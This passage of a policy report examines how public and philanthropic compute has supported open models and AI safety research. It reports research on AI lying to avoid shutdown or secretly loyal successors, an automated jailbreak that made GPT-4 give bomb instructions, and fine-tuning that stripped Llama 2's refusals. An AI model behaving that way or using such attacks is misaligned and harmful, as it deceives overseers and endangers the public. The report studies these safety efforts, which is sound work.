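If all seven sites go ahead, the EU would contribute up to €5 billion and member states would match it. The Commission hopes this €10 billion will attract another €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The other €4 billion, for the expansion phase, depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on.

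The original deadline for all bids was 12 November. A notice from early November in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline for medium sites to February so that governments can finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. The winners would then have up to 18 months to start operating, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

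On that schedule, the first sites would open at their initial size by the second half of 2028. If the largest private site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eight times its present size by then. The minimum capacity for a large gigafactory, even after expansion, is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

Some potential bidders have become less keen. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report in which three unnamed participants in the application process described growing scepticism about the business model. Industry experts interviewed for the same report said that very few companies are willing to rent chips to train their own models. They also objected that the tender requires an even split between training and inference, when about 70% of current demand is for inference. This evidence is second-hand, and some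 of it comes from people who would benefit from better terms, but the repeated extensions are consistent with it.

#### How much would be public

The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more member states must at least match that. The EU and the states get access time in proportion to what they contribute. If the states match the EU exactly, about a third of the hours will be public, and the companies can use or sell the rest. The companies must also pay the running costs.

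At their minimum expanded size, the seven sites would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The public third would be about 204,000, split equally between the EU and the states. Even if the EU gave its entire share of 102,000 to one safety lab, the lab would have almost exactly as much computing as OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, several years before the sites would reach full size.

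The EU is unlikely to do that, because its supercomputer time has to serve many users. The regulation provides free access for public bodies, companies working on EU-funded research, and SMEs and fast-growing companies (scale-ups) doing their own innovation. EuroHPC JU's governing board must also correct any serious imbalance between types of user. A private nonprofit that was neither a public body nor an SME would need EU research funding or some other route to free time.

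Two provisions offer such a route. The EU can give free time to European projects that develop open frontier models. EuroHPC JU would choose these projects through an open competition. Its governing board can also write special access rules for projects it considers strategic or related to security. A safety lab that published its models could enter the competition, and one that had to keep them secret could ask the board to recognise its work as strategic. No lab has tested either route because the sites do not exist. Still, the regulation explicitly provides for free public compute for training frontier models, which neither NAIRR nor Britain's access routes do.

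Companies will control the other two-thirds of the hours. EuroHPC JU told bidders they could bring in "anchor customers", including international cloud companies, which could keep operational control over the capacity they use. So a European gigafactory could serve Claude or ChatGPT to paying customers while a safety group used the public hours. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure bidders can get chips.

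### Applied startups or frontier models

Interface thinks the European debate concentrates too much on frontier models. Supporters of gigafactories assume that demand will follow once the machines exist, while critics think public investment is misdirected because they see few European companies training frontier models. Interface replies to the critics that most companies that need AI computing are not trying to compete with OpenAI. It wants public machines designed not only for frontier training but also for startups that apply AI in fields such as healthcare, space and defence.

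Its evidence comes from ten interviews in Poland with five such startups, GAIA's host and four industry or research organisations. All five startups said the cost of computing was an important constraint. Four wanted public compute mainly for training, but none described large language models as its core work. Six of the ten respondents thought data was a fundamental bottleneck, and half worried about bureaucracy. One founder wanted a decision within two to four weeks, a deadline that Playground and Fast Lane comfortably meet.

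Kasztelnik compares a factory to a venture capital investor, except that it takes no shares. A startup uses free computing until its product succeeds on the market, then moves to a commercial cloud or its own machines and leaves the capacity for somebody else. This replaces some of the money a startup would otherwise raise from investors, but it assumes that the startup will soon support itself from revenue. A lab that never intended to sell anything would have no reason to leave, which would conflict with the idea of passing capacity from one startup to the next.

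The case for training frontier models in Europe rests on competitiveness and safety. The Council expects the regions that can develop these models at scale to lead in innovation and attract the best researchers. Juijn and colleagues give the safety argument for a "CERN for AI", which is that Europe should not rely on foreign companies to make these models trustworthy. A successful AI application, such as a healthcare startup's scanner for lung disease, does little to address either concern.

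Interface's interviews cannot settle this disagreement. Interface chose startups that were not building frontier models, so their lack of interest in frontier training is no surprise. The Polish factories were also not running, so the founders could only describe what they expected to need. Interface acknowledges these limits and does not claim that its findings represent frontier developers.

It also concedes that most of the startups would probably be satisfied with a commercial cloud that kept their data in Europe, protected their intellectual property and allowed independent audits. This weakens the case for public machines, because a government could then help the startups with cash or vouchers. A nonprofit that wanted to train a frontier model would have much more trouble finding a commercial substitute, because a large enough voucher would cost billions and the nonprofit would be competing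 with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same chips.

Interface's approach has practical advantages for safety researchers with smaller projects, who also need quick decisions, engineers they can reach easily, and machines isolated well enough to protect a model from being copied. Five hundred Fast Lane awards would use 25 million GPU hours, less than a single 25,000-chip factory's industrial quota for one year, and could support many controlled experiments. But results from small models might not hold for larger ones, and the EU would need to use some of its compute for large open models to help researchers find out.

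## What has been trained and studied on donated compute

Developers have used public supercomputers to train large language models that they did not have to sell, while safety researchers have used donated compute for much smaller experiments. The language models show how much computing a government will give to one project and how far that project remains from the frontier.

### Language models trained on public machines

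The first serious attempt was BLOOM, released in July 2022 by BigScience, a volunteer collaboration of researchers. The French state gave them time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where they trained the model on 384 A100 chips for about three and a half months. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 two years earlier. Google's PaLM, released three months before BLOOM, took about six times as much.

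Switzerland went much further. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's (CSCS) Alps machine. The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Its main run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU hours, which implies a utilisation of about 32%. At the rental prices used above, those hours would cost $20–36 million, about what Anthropic appears to spend on research compute in a day.

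In October 2026 the same project released Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and sound. The project continued training the earlier models, using another 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). This brought that version's total training compute to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It appears to be the largest openly documented training effort on a public machine, although BLOOM has more parameters.

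| Model | Machine | GPU hours | Training FLOP | Largest run at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay | 1.1 million, on A100s | 3.9 × 10²³ | about 6 times larger |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps | 6 million, on GH200s | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 74 times larger |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Alps | about 2 million more, shared with the smaller model | 7.6 × 10²⁴ in total | about 330 times larger, if Epoch's trend held |

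The 2025 comparison is with Grok 4. The 2026 comparison assumes a training run five times the size of Grok 4's, and may be too high for the reasons given earlier. Even so, the gap between the best public effort and the frontier grew more than tenfold from BLOOM to the first Apertus, although the public effort's training compute grew seventeenfold. Apertus used about a third as much training compute as GPT-4 and came out two and a half years later.

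Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, but here comparing the models by ability gives the same result. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models, whose makers publish the data and code as well as the weights, still trail models whose makers publish only the weights. However, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including some weights-only models.

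#### What Alps gave the project

The Apertus team got something close to what a lab without customers would need. A publicly owned centre gave this one noncommercial project a large part of its machine, Alps, to train a general-purpose model, which makes it the nearest thing to a precedent for the replacement view. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps (2026)* reports 10,752 GH200 chips in the machine's main AI section, about twice as many as Isambard-AI has. The team used up to 4,096 of them at once, or 38%, over several months. No award through the ordinary access routes in Britain or at EuroHPC comes close to that.

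The centre also changed how it ran the machine. Early runs on 2,048 chips were erratic, partly because file storage was too slow and partly because of a fault in Nvidia's driver. Engineers at CSCS moved the data to faster storage, switched off the faulty feature and patched the operating system to stop servers crashing. They gave the project its own queue, with spare servers to replace broken ones, and extended the time limit on jobs to 48 hours. The researchers could alter the software on their servers without waiting for the centre's staff.

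Even after these repairs, overheads took up much of the time. At the speed Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured on 4,096 chips, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days, but they estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU hours. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU hours out of an allocation of about 9 million. If experiments and failed runs account for much of the difference, a public lab needs spare compute as much as a commercial one does.

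The French model Lucie 7B used its hours much less efficiently than Apertus. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model (2026)* reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 H100 hours on Jean Zay, roughly 5% of what the machine's H100 section supplies in a year. The same six-operations rule gives about 10²³ FLOP, only 5% of what the chips could have done in those hours at peak speed. At Apertus's utilisation, the training would have taken fewer than 90,000 hours.

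#### Who paid the researchers

The Apertus report credits a compute grant from CSCS and mentions no sum of money. The 17 core team members worked at ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss federal universities that presumably paid their salaries. The project therefore did not need customers, and it gives its models away under licences that allow commercial use.

Other European projects have had to combine several sources of support. *It's All Training (2026)*, a paper on training language models entirely on synthetic text, credits EuroHPC for time on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, the French agency GENCI for time on Jean Zay, and the German innovation agency SPRIN-D for funding. The OpenEuroLLM consortium has guaranteed time on four EuroHPC supercomputers for the rest of its project. In March 2026 it still expected to need more compute to carry out its plan to train a model with 8 billion parameters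 and then a larger one (OpenEuroLLM (2026)).

#### Safety work inside Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues built a safeguard against memorization into the training of Apertus and tested it. The "Goldfish" method leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model cannot memorize whole passages. The larger Apertus model did not reproduce texts word for word even when they appeared 128 times in its training data, and its performance on other tasks did not suffer. The method protects privacy and copyright more than it guards against deception, but an outsider with access only to a finished model could not have run the experiment.

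The team also planted synthetic text in the training data so that researchers could later study memorisation and data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Because the project publishes versions of the model saved during training, other researchers can look for when a behaviour appeared.

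### Chips for companies in India and South Korea

India may have made the largest award of chips to a single model developer. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a national language model under its IndiaAI Mission programme. It reportedly promised the company about 4,000 H100s for six months, or 17.5 million GPU hours. At 40% utilisation the chips could supply 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than GPT-4's training took. The programme obtains its chips from private data-centre companies and subsidises their use, so a government can make an award on this scale without first building a supercomputer.

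In return, the government wanted Sarvam to build a model from scratch in India that was fluent in Indian languages and could serve the whole population. It did not ask the company to stop selling its products. Sarvam already had venture capital investors and sold language and speech software to businesses, so the chips reduced how much money it had to raise but did not change its business model.

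In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to compete for continued help with chips, data and staff. It wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, and it planned to drop teams at regular reviews. All the lead companies except Upstage belonged to large groups with income from telecoms, games, internet services or electronics.

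These cases weaken the assumption that free compute relieves the pressure to race. A Korean team that spends six months making its model safer and falls behind on performance could lose its support at the next review, so the pressure comes from a ministry instead of customers. Both governments wanted national capability. A country that wanted safety research would have to write a different contract.

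### Changing what a model reads about AI

Geodesic Research, a small safety group in Cambridge, has run one of the clearest safety experiments to use public compute. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about AI, including novels about murderous machines and papers that warn of deception. Safety researchers had worried that a model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

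The team trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most of the material about AI. For the third, it added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses badly, for example by lying to avoid being shut down. For the fourth, it added a similar quantity in which the AI chooses well.

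The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The bad action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or the chance to keep running. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI. The team wrote its synthetic documents to match only the scenarios based on articles, and held out the scenarios based on textbooks to test whether any effect carried over to them.

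| What the model read | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover and persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. Training on those examples lowered average scores on seven standard tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

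The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The ordinary model chose badly 45% of the time and the one given bad examples 51%, both close to the 50% expected from picking at random, so neither had much preference either way. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after the later training that model behaved better than the ordinary one. The experiment is stronger evidence that researchers can teach a small model to prefer the good answer than that science fiction makes models behave worse.

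Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak to attempt such tasks. They could do only one run per version, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Each full run took about 20,000 H100 hours, worth $68,000 to $119,000 at the rental prices above. Each used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The group reused an existing model for the ordinary version, so the main comparison needed three new full runs, or 60,000 H100 hours, which Isambard-AI can supply in about eleven hours.

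The paper credits the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing with access to Isambard and thanks Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for making the computing possible. It does not break down the hours by source, so the public share could be anywhere from a small part to most of the work. One co-author worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The team also used commercial models to write some of its synthetic documents and Claude to write the test questions, so it still depended partly on the companies it hoped to influence.

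### Looking inside large open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), one of the NSF's featured NAIRR projects, addresses a different shortage. Anyone may download an open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but the largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A researcher who wants to study its internal workings needs at least two eight-chip servers and the skill to spread the model across them.

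*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Much stronger open models were available. The team concluded that engineering and infrastructure problems, as well as a shortage of good models, were keeping researchers on weak ones.

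Their solution is to keep one copy of a large model running and let many people experiment on it. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal values to read or change. Software called NNsight turns the program into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to the server. The server inserts those operations into the model's calculation as it runs, then returns only the results the researcher asked for.

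In the paper's example, a user raises the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model as it completes the phrase "The truth is the". The change takes three lines of code and makes the model reverse the phrase's meaning, answering with a word such as "lie". Safety researchers could use the same method to look for internal signs of deception in a model fifty times larger, without loading that model themselves.

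Sharing one running copy of a model among research groups uses much less public compute than awarding hours to each group separately. On an ordinary supercomputer, ten groups studying Llama 3.1 would each load their own copy and leave it idle while they thought about the results. Sixteen chips running a shared copy could serve all ten. Running them all year would use about 140,000 GPU hours, which is less than the maximum award on Britain's Innovator route.

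The service is a tool rather than a safety result. It works only on models whose weights its operators hold, which excludes closed models such as Claude. When the paper appeared, the best closed models already scored higher than the open ones.

### A philanthropic cluster for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, has tried the same idea with private donations. It gives researchers free access to a cluster of chips and pays staff to support them. The cluster's documentation describes 256 A100s in 32 servers hosted on Oracle's cloud, though the cluster appears to have since shrunk to 80 chips. At its larger size, it had about 1.5% of Isambard-AI's capacity and could have provided about 10²⁴ FLOP in a full year, enough to train DeepSeek-V2 once.

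Unlike every public programme, CAIS accepts only safety research. Its *New Project Approval Form* limits researchers to safety projects that CAIS staff have approved. Work that makes models generally more capable is out of scope, even if it would make them safer as a side effect. For example, a project that improved a model's reasoning in the hope of reducing dangerous mistakes would not qualify, although it would suit several government schemes well.

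Once accepted, a full project has no limit on chips or GPU hours. The leader can add four collaborators without asking. Three times a year, the leader reports on progress and can request an extension. A single job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and jobs that need few chips get priority in the queue. These job rules suit a team that runs many short experiments, but they would make training a large model awkward even if the cluster were big enough.

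The cluster does not pay its users. According to *Compute Cluster*, CAIS accepts new outside applicants only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, so the cluster's users tend to have money for staff. Most of the named users are professors at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich.

About 50 papers appear on its list of supported research. In one of the best known, Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to automatically generate text that makes GPT-4 and other systems ignore their safety training and give instructions for building a bomb. They developed the attack on small open models, and it also worked on the large closed ones. This is a clear example of a modest amount of compute producing a result about a frontier model, since GPT-4 was one at the time.

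Another group showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful requests to below 1%. A third built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and judges from the answers whether it lied. An evaluation of how far people can trust GPT models won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. David Bau, who works on NDIF, co-wrote five papers on the list, which suggests that the same researchers use both public and philanthropic compute.

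CAIS may have supplied much or little of the computing for any of these papers, and some would have appeared without it. The list also includes papers on finding malware and software bugs, which are not closely related to frontier safety. Still, the list is long for so small a machine, whereas London Economics' headline findings on Isambard-AI and Dawn did not include safety. Choosing projects for their value to safety seems to have mattered more than the number of chips.

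### How the record fits the three kinds of safety work

Donated compute has been most useful for testing existing models. A few chips can be enough for this work, and the cluster's users have even found faults in closed frontier systems. Donated compute has also supported controlled experiments on small models, such as Geodesic's. Nobody has yet used it to train a frontier model for safety research. Apertus comes closest because its developers control all of its training, but it is much too small to show behaviours that appear only in the most capable models.

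A small amount of public compute could fill a gap between the second and third kinds of work. Tice and colleagues do not know whether their result holds for larger models, but they found that most of the benefit came from adding the good examples at the very end of training. After assistant training, models given the examples only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens had their bad choices reduced to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout training.

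A researcher could add the same stage to Apertus, whose weights and training code are public. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1 billion tokens would take about 400 GPU hours at the speed of its original run. If the stage had to grow in proportion to the model's earlier 15 trillion training tokens, it would need about 10,000 hours, the maximum for one British Gateway award. Assistant training and testing would take more hours. The model would still be far behind the frontier, but ten times larger than any in the original experiment.

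## The costs that free compute leaves unpaid and the dependence it creates

Renting the 10,000 GPU hours that might be enough to add Geodesic's final training stage to Apertus would cost $34,000 to $60,000. An engineer to run the experiment costs several times as much per year, and most public programmes leave applicants to find that money themselves. For example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what frontier models can do on their own, paid six technical staff between about $145,000 and $244,000 each, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its 2024 tax return.

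### How much of a budget free compute could cover

METR's summary lists salaries and total spending but has no separate figure for compute. Subtracting salaries and grants from a nonprofit's total spending gives an upper limit on what it spent on compute, and therefore on what free compute could have saved it.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, including $4.1 million on salaries. The *Form 990* (2025) tax return of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, appears to show $4.9 million for staff, $0.3 million for grants and $1.3 million for everything else. MIRI is best known for theoretical work, which needs few chips.

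| | MIRI, 2024 | METR, 2024 | Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $6.5 million | $8.2 million | $34.5 billion |
| Staff | 75% | about 50% | no separate figure |
| Most that free compute could cover | 20% | about 50% | 55% |

Anthropic's 55% is based on its actual compute bill, but the nonprofits' true shares must be lower than the table shows because the same money also has to cover rent, travel and outside contractors. At the rental prices used earlier, the three full training runs in Geodesic's experiment would have cost the equivalent of 2% to 4% of METR's budget.

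METR's accounts may understate how much computing it uses, since OpenAI and Anthropic have given it what its website calls "access and compute credits". Even so, free compute could not keep METR going. The largest award on Britain's AI Open Access route is worth up to $8.4 million, slightly more than METR spent in all of 2024. If METR could have received one, it would still have needed to raise $4.1 million for salaries.

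Training models is expensive for a nonprofit. The Allen Institute for AI, which builds open language models but is not a safety organisation, spent $145 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic appears to spend that much on research compute in four or five days.

### Data, engineers, closed models and security

Some safety data has to come from people. METR, for example, had to study experienced open-source programmers to find that they systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. Synthetic data is easier to cover with an award of supercomputer hours, because a team can use the hours to run an open model that writes the documents.

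An award's value depends partly on the engineers who use it. At Apertus's utilisation, the French Lucie project would have saved more than 480,000 H100 hours, worth $1.6–2.9 million at the same rental prices. That is enough to pay eight engineers $200,000 each for a year. Hiring even two might have saved more than it cost, but a team cannot turn spare compute hours into wages. A specialist at the computing centre can help, as at INCITE and Alps, but one who supports four or five projects will not rewrite the training software for each.

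Closed models are harder to access because no public machine holds a copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. METR's founder writes in *elizabethbarnes s quick takes* that labs give METR free access for evaluations and that several also provide it for other research. She lists this access among METR's conflicting incentives. A government could pay for queries instead, which would make researchers less beholden to the labs. But researchers could still examine a model's internals only if the developer agreed or the law required it.

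Protecting weights on a shared machine also costs money. Isambard-AI, for example, has had more than 4,000 users. A team can encrypt a dangerous model in storage, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to run it, and an administrator or an intruder with the same privileges could then copy them. The usual precautions are to give the team whole servers, separate them from the rest of the network and vet the staff who maintain them. Those servers sit idle when the team isn't using them. A frontier lab would probably want these precautions and more before it let outsiders run its weights on a university's computer, so even a developer willing to share them might refuse.

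### Whether researchers lack chips or colleagues

The best-known evidence on this question is a survey by CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, which published the results in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June 2022.

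Researchers in one survey answered questions about the project that had contributed most to their field. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success according to 90% of them, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

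A shortage of compute still led 76% of respondents to revise projects at least sometimes over the previous two years, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. The heaviest users worried most about future access, especially those in universities. CSET concluded that large public awards could widen the gap between heavy users and other researchers, because heavy users would be the keenest to apply.

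When Gelles and colleagues asked what government help would be useful, allowing more than one answer, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Grants probably came first because a researcher can spend them on any of the others. One respondent wanted taxes to pay for "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware".

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because most people answered it five months before ChatGPT came out and few respondents worked on the safety of large language models. A researcher who studies deception today probably needs more chips than the typical respondent did.

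Newer evidence is less systematic. The heavy demand for NAIRR time suggests that many researchers want compute. METR's founder writes that its recruiting is partly constrained by fundraising, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". Free supercomputer time would not help METR match those salaries. Shortages of staff and compute also make each other worse, because a group has less use for chips if it cannot hire engineers, and a lack of chips gives engineers a reason to join an AI company instead.

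### Whether free compute adds safety work

A gift of compute to a frontier lab may not increase its safety research at all. Suppose a lab plans to spend 100 units of its own compute on safety, and a government then gives it 60 units that it may use only for safety. Without breaking the terms, the lab can use the 60 free units for part of the planned work and move 60 of its own to training a better product, which leaves its safety compute at 100. If it moves nothing, its safety compute rises to 160, so the gift can add anything from 0 to 60 units.

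A lab cannot move more than it had planned to spend, so the smallest possible increase is

smallest increase = max(0, gift − planned safety compute).

| Gift | Own safety compute planned | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, but applied to $12 billion a year it gives about $720 million. That is at least two and a half times the value of a year of Isambard-AI, so Anthropic could use the entire machine without doing any more safety research than it had planned. A full year of Solstice, worth about $4.8 billion, would add at least $4.1 billion worth of compute for safety research beyond what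 Anthropic had planned.

Anthropic runs its compute as one pool, and even a manager acting in good faith will naturally give the next batch of chips to another team if safety researchers already have plenty.

A government could require the lab to maintain its own safety spending, but it would need to know what the lab would have spent without the free compute. That is hard to check because Gan quotes Anthropic as planning its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A promise to hold safety spending at last year's level would also offer little protection, because Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure grew fourfold in the year to mid-2026. If research compute grew at the same rate, safety's share of it could fall from 6% to about 1.5% in a year with no cut in dollars.

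In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on aligning superintelligent AI. This pledge has the same weakness, because the amount was fixed while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. A fifth of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 would have been no more than about 2% of what it was using two years later. A pledge to maintain a share of total compute would be better because the amount would grow with the total.

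A smaller award can still add safety work if it supports something the lab would not otherwise do. A lab has little commercial reason to give outsiders chips to spend a long time searching for faults that might delay its next release, or to train a deceptive model and publish everything it learns. If the award covers only that kind of work, the lab has no existing budget for it that it could cut in response.

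Gifts of compute to organisations with no product are safer still. If free compute saved METR $300,000 it had planned to spend on chips, METR could hire another researcher or two, so the money would still go to safety. Safety work could lose some of that money if METR's donors decided it needed them less, though many of them would probably give to another safety group.

### Adding a public source to Gan's model

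Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up compute when a lab does more safety research. In the model, a lab divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, which makes models more powerful, *s* for safety research and *i* for serving customers, so that

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months, AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the speed of learning relative to the start is

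½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%).

Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

If the extra compute comes from customers, they get less service while AI advances at the same pace. If it comes from capability research, AI advances more slowly. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but people are exposed to each level for longer, and customers wait longer for the finished system. Gan compares how much each source reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service customers lose.

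Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends largely on how much compute customers could use once that research ends and frees its chips. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, delay would deprive them of a lot, and taking safety compute from them now is the smaller loss. Below that threshold, slowing capability research is the smaller loss. The threshold rises when a lab devotes more of its compute to research. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes from those accounts that capability research should give up the compute. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the true research share could be low enough to reverse that conclusion.

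Gan takes the lab's total compute as given and does not consider a public source. If a government supplied an amount *g*, measured as a share of the lab's own compute, total safety compute would be *s* + *g*, and the lab would not have to take any compute from customers or capability research. Taxpayers would pay for the added compute.

With *g* at 9.8%, the lab would reach the 14.8% in Gan's main example, where the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the fall is an illustration of the model, not a prediction. For a lab that spent as much on compute as Anthropic did in 2026, 9.8% would be about $2.4 billion a year, or half of Solstice's time. That is a fifth of the $12 billion needed to replace Anthropic's research compute, and much closer to what a government might give.

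The lab's compute doubles every six months in the model, so the gift would have to double too. Timing also matters a great deal, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. Isambard-AI took about 21 months from funding to full service, by which time Gan's 18-month period would be over. Only existing machines, or chips the government can rent at once, would help.

The lab could also respond by moving its own compute. If it received a gift for safety research worth 5% of its compute and moved the same amount of its own from safety to capability research, safety research would stay the same and capability research would grow from 50% to 55%. Gan's equations imply that the lab would then finish about half a month sooner, leaving less time for safety research and slightly raising the risk.

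Public compute doesn't slow capability research, even when the lab uses it as intended. In Gan's main example, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers, because the slowdown provides extra time. A government able to regulate the lab might do better to require it to move compute from capability research to safety, which would also cost taxpayers less.

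### Pressure from customers and pressure from a government

A lab that relies on a single government machine can lose all its compute in one decision, while a lab with thousands of customers can survive losing any one of them. Having many customers does not necessarily give a lab much freedom, though, since most of them want similar things and may all leave when a rival releases a better model. They push a lab to release quickly and to spend on whatever sells.

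Governments exert pressure mostly through topics, deadlines and renewals. The US pilot made safety a lower priority within months of its first call, INCITE reviews even its three-year awards every year, and British ministers can pause other users' work on Isambard-AI. None of these programmes had to tell researchers what to conclude. A group that needs another award next year can see which subjects the government prefers and may not submit proposals on others, and nobody outside the group would notice.

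A defender of state support can argue that most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the lab responsible, so the lab's customers have little reason to pay for preventing one. A government is accountable, at least in principle, to all those people. It can fund research that will never make a profit, and unlike a philanthropist, it can order a company to open its models to inspection. State support can also survive a change of governing party. Britain has had one since its AI Security Institute began, yet the institute received more money in the autumn 2026 Budget.

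The first argument against relying on public compute is that governments want powerful AI too. South Korea planned to drop teams that fell behind the leading foreign models, and the goals of Genesis include faster design of weapons components. If a safety lab found a dangerous capability, its sponsor might want to use it. Officials could also classify the results, and a lab with no other source of compute would find it hard to object.

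Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks greater state control of frontier AI is inevitable because the security risks are real and the labs depend on the government's goodwill. He describes officials asking to be involved in decisions, and developers agreeing, though no law requires it. He fears that power will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". If his prediction is right, a lab with customers will also face state pressure, though it will have more money to resist it.

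Leicht also thinks the dependence is mutual, because the American government needs the frontier labs to keep its strategic lead and to support the stock market. With that much at stake in the labs' commercial success, the government may pass commercial pressure on to the safety researchers it pays, so public support may not free them from it.

The record so far supports a modest version of this worry. Priorities have drifted, in the United States under both Biden and Trump, but there is no clear example of a government cancelling a safety group's compute because it disliked the findings. Most groups have received too little compute for the threat of losing it to matter much. The government would gain more power over a lab as public compute replaced more of the lab's revenue. A professor who loses 10,000 hours can rent replacements, but a lab that depended on the state for several billion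 dollars of compute a year would have no other source.

### Ways to limit the dependence

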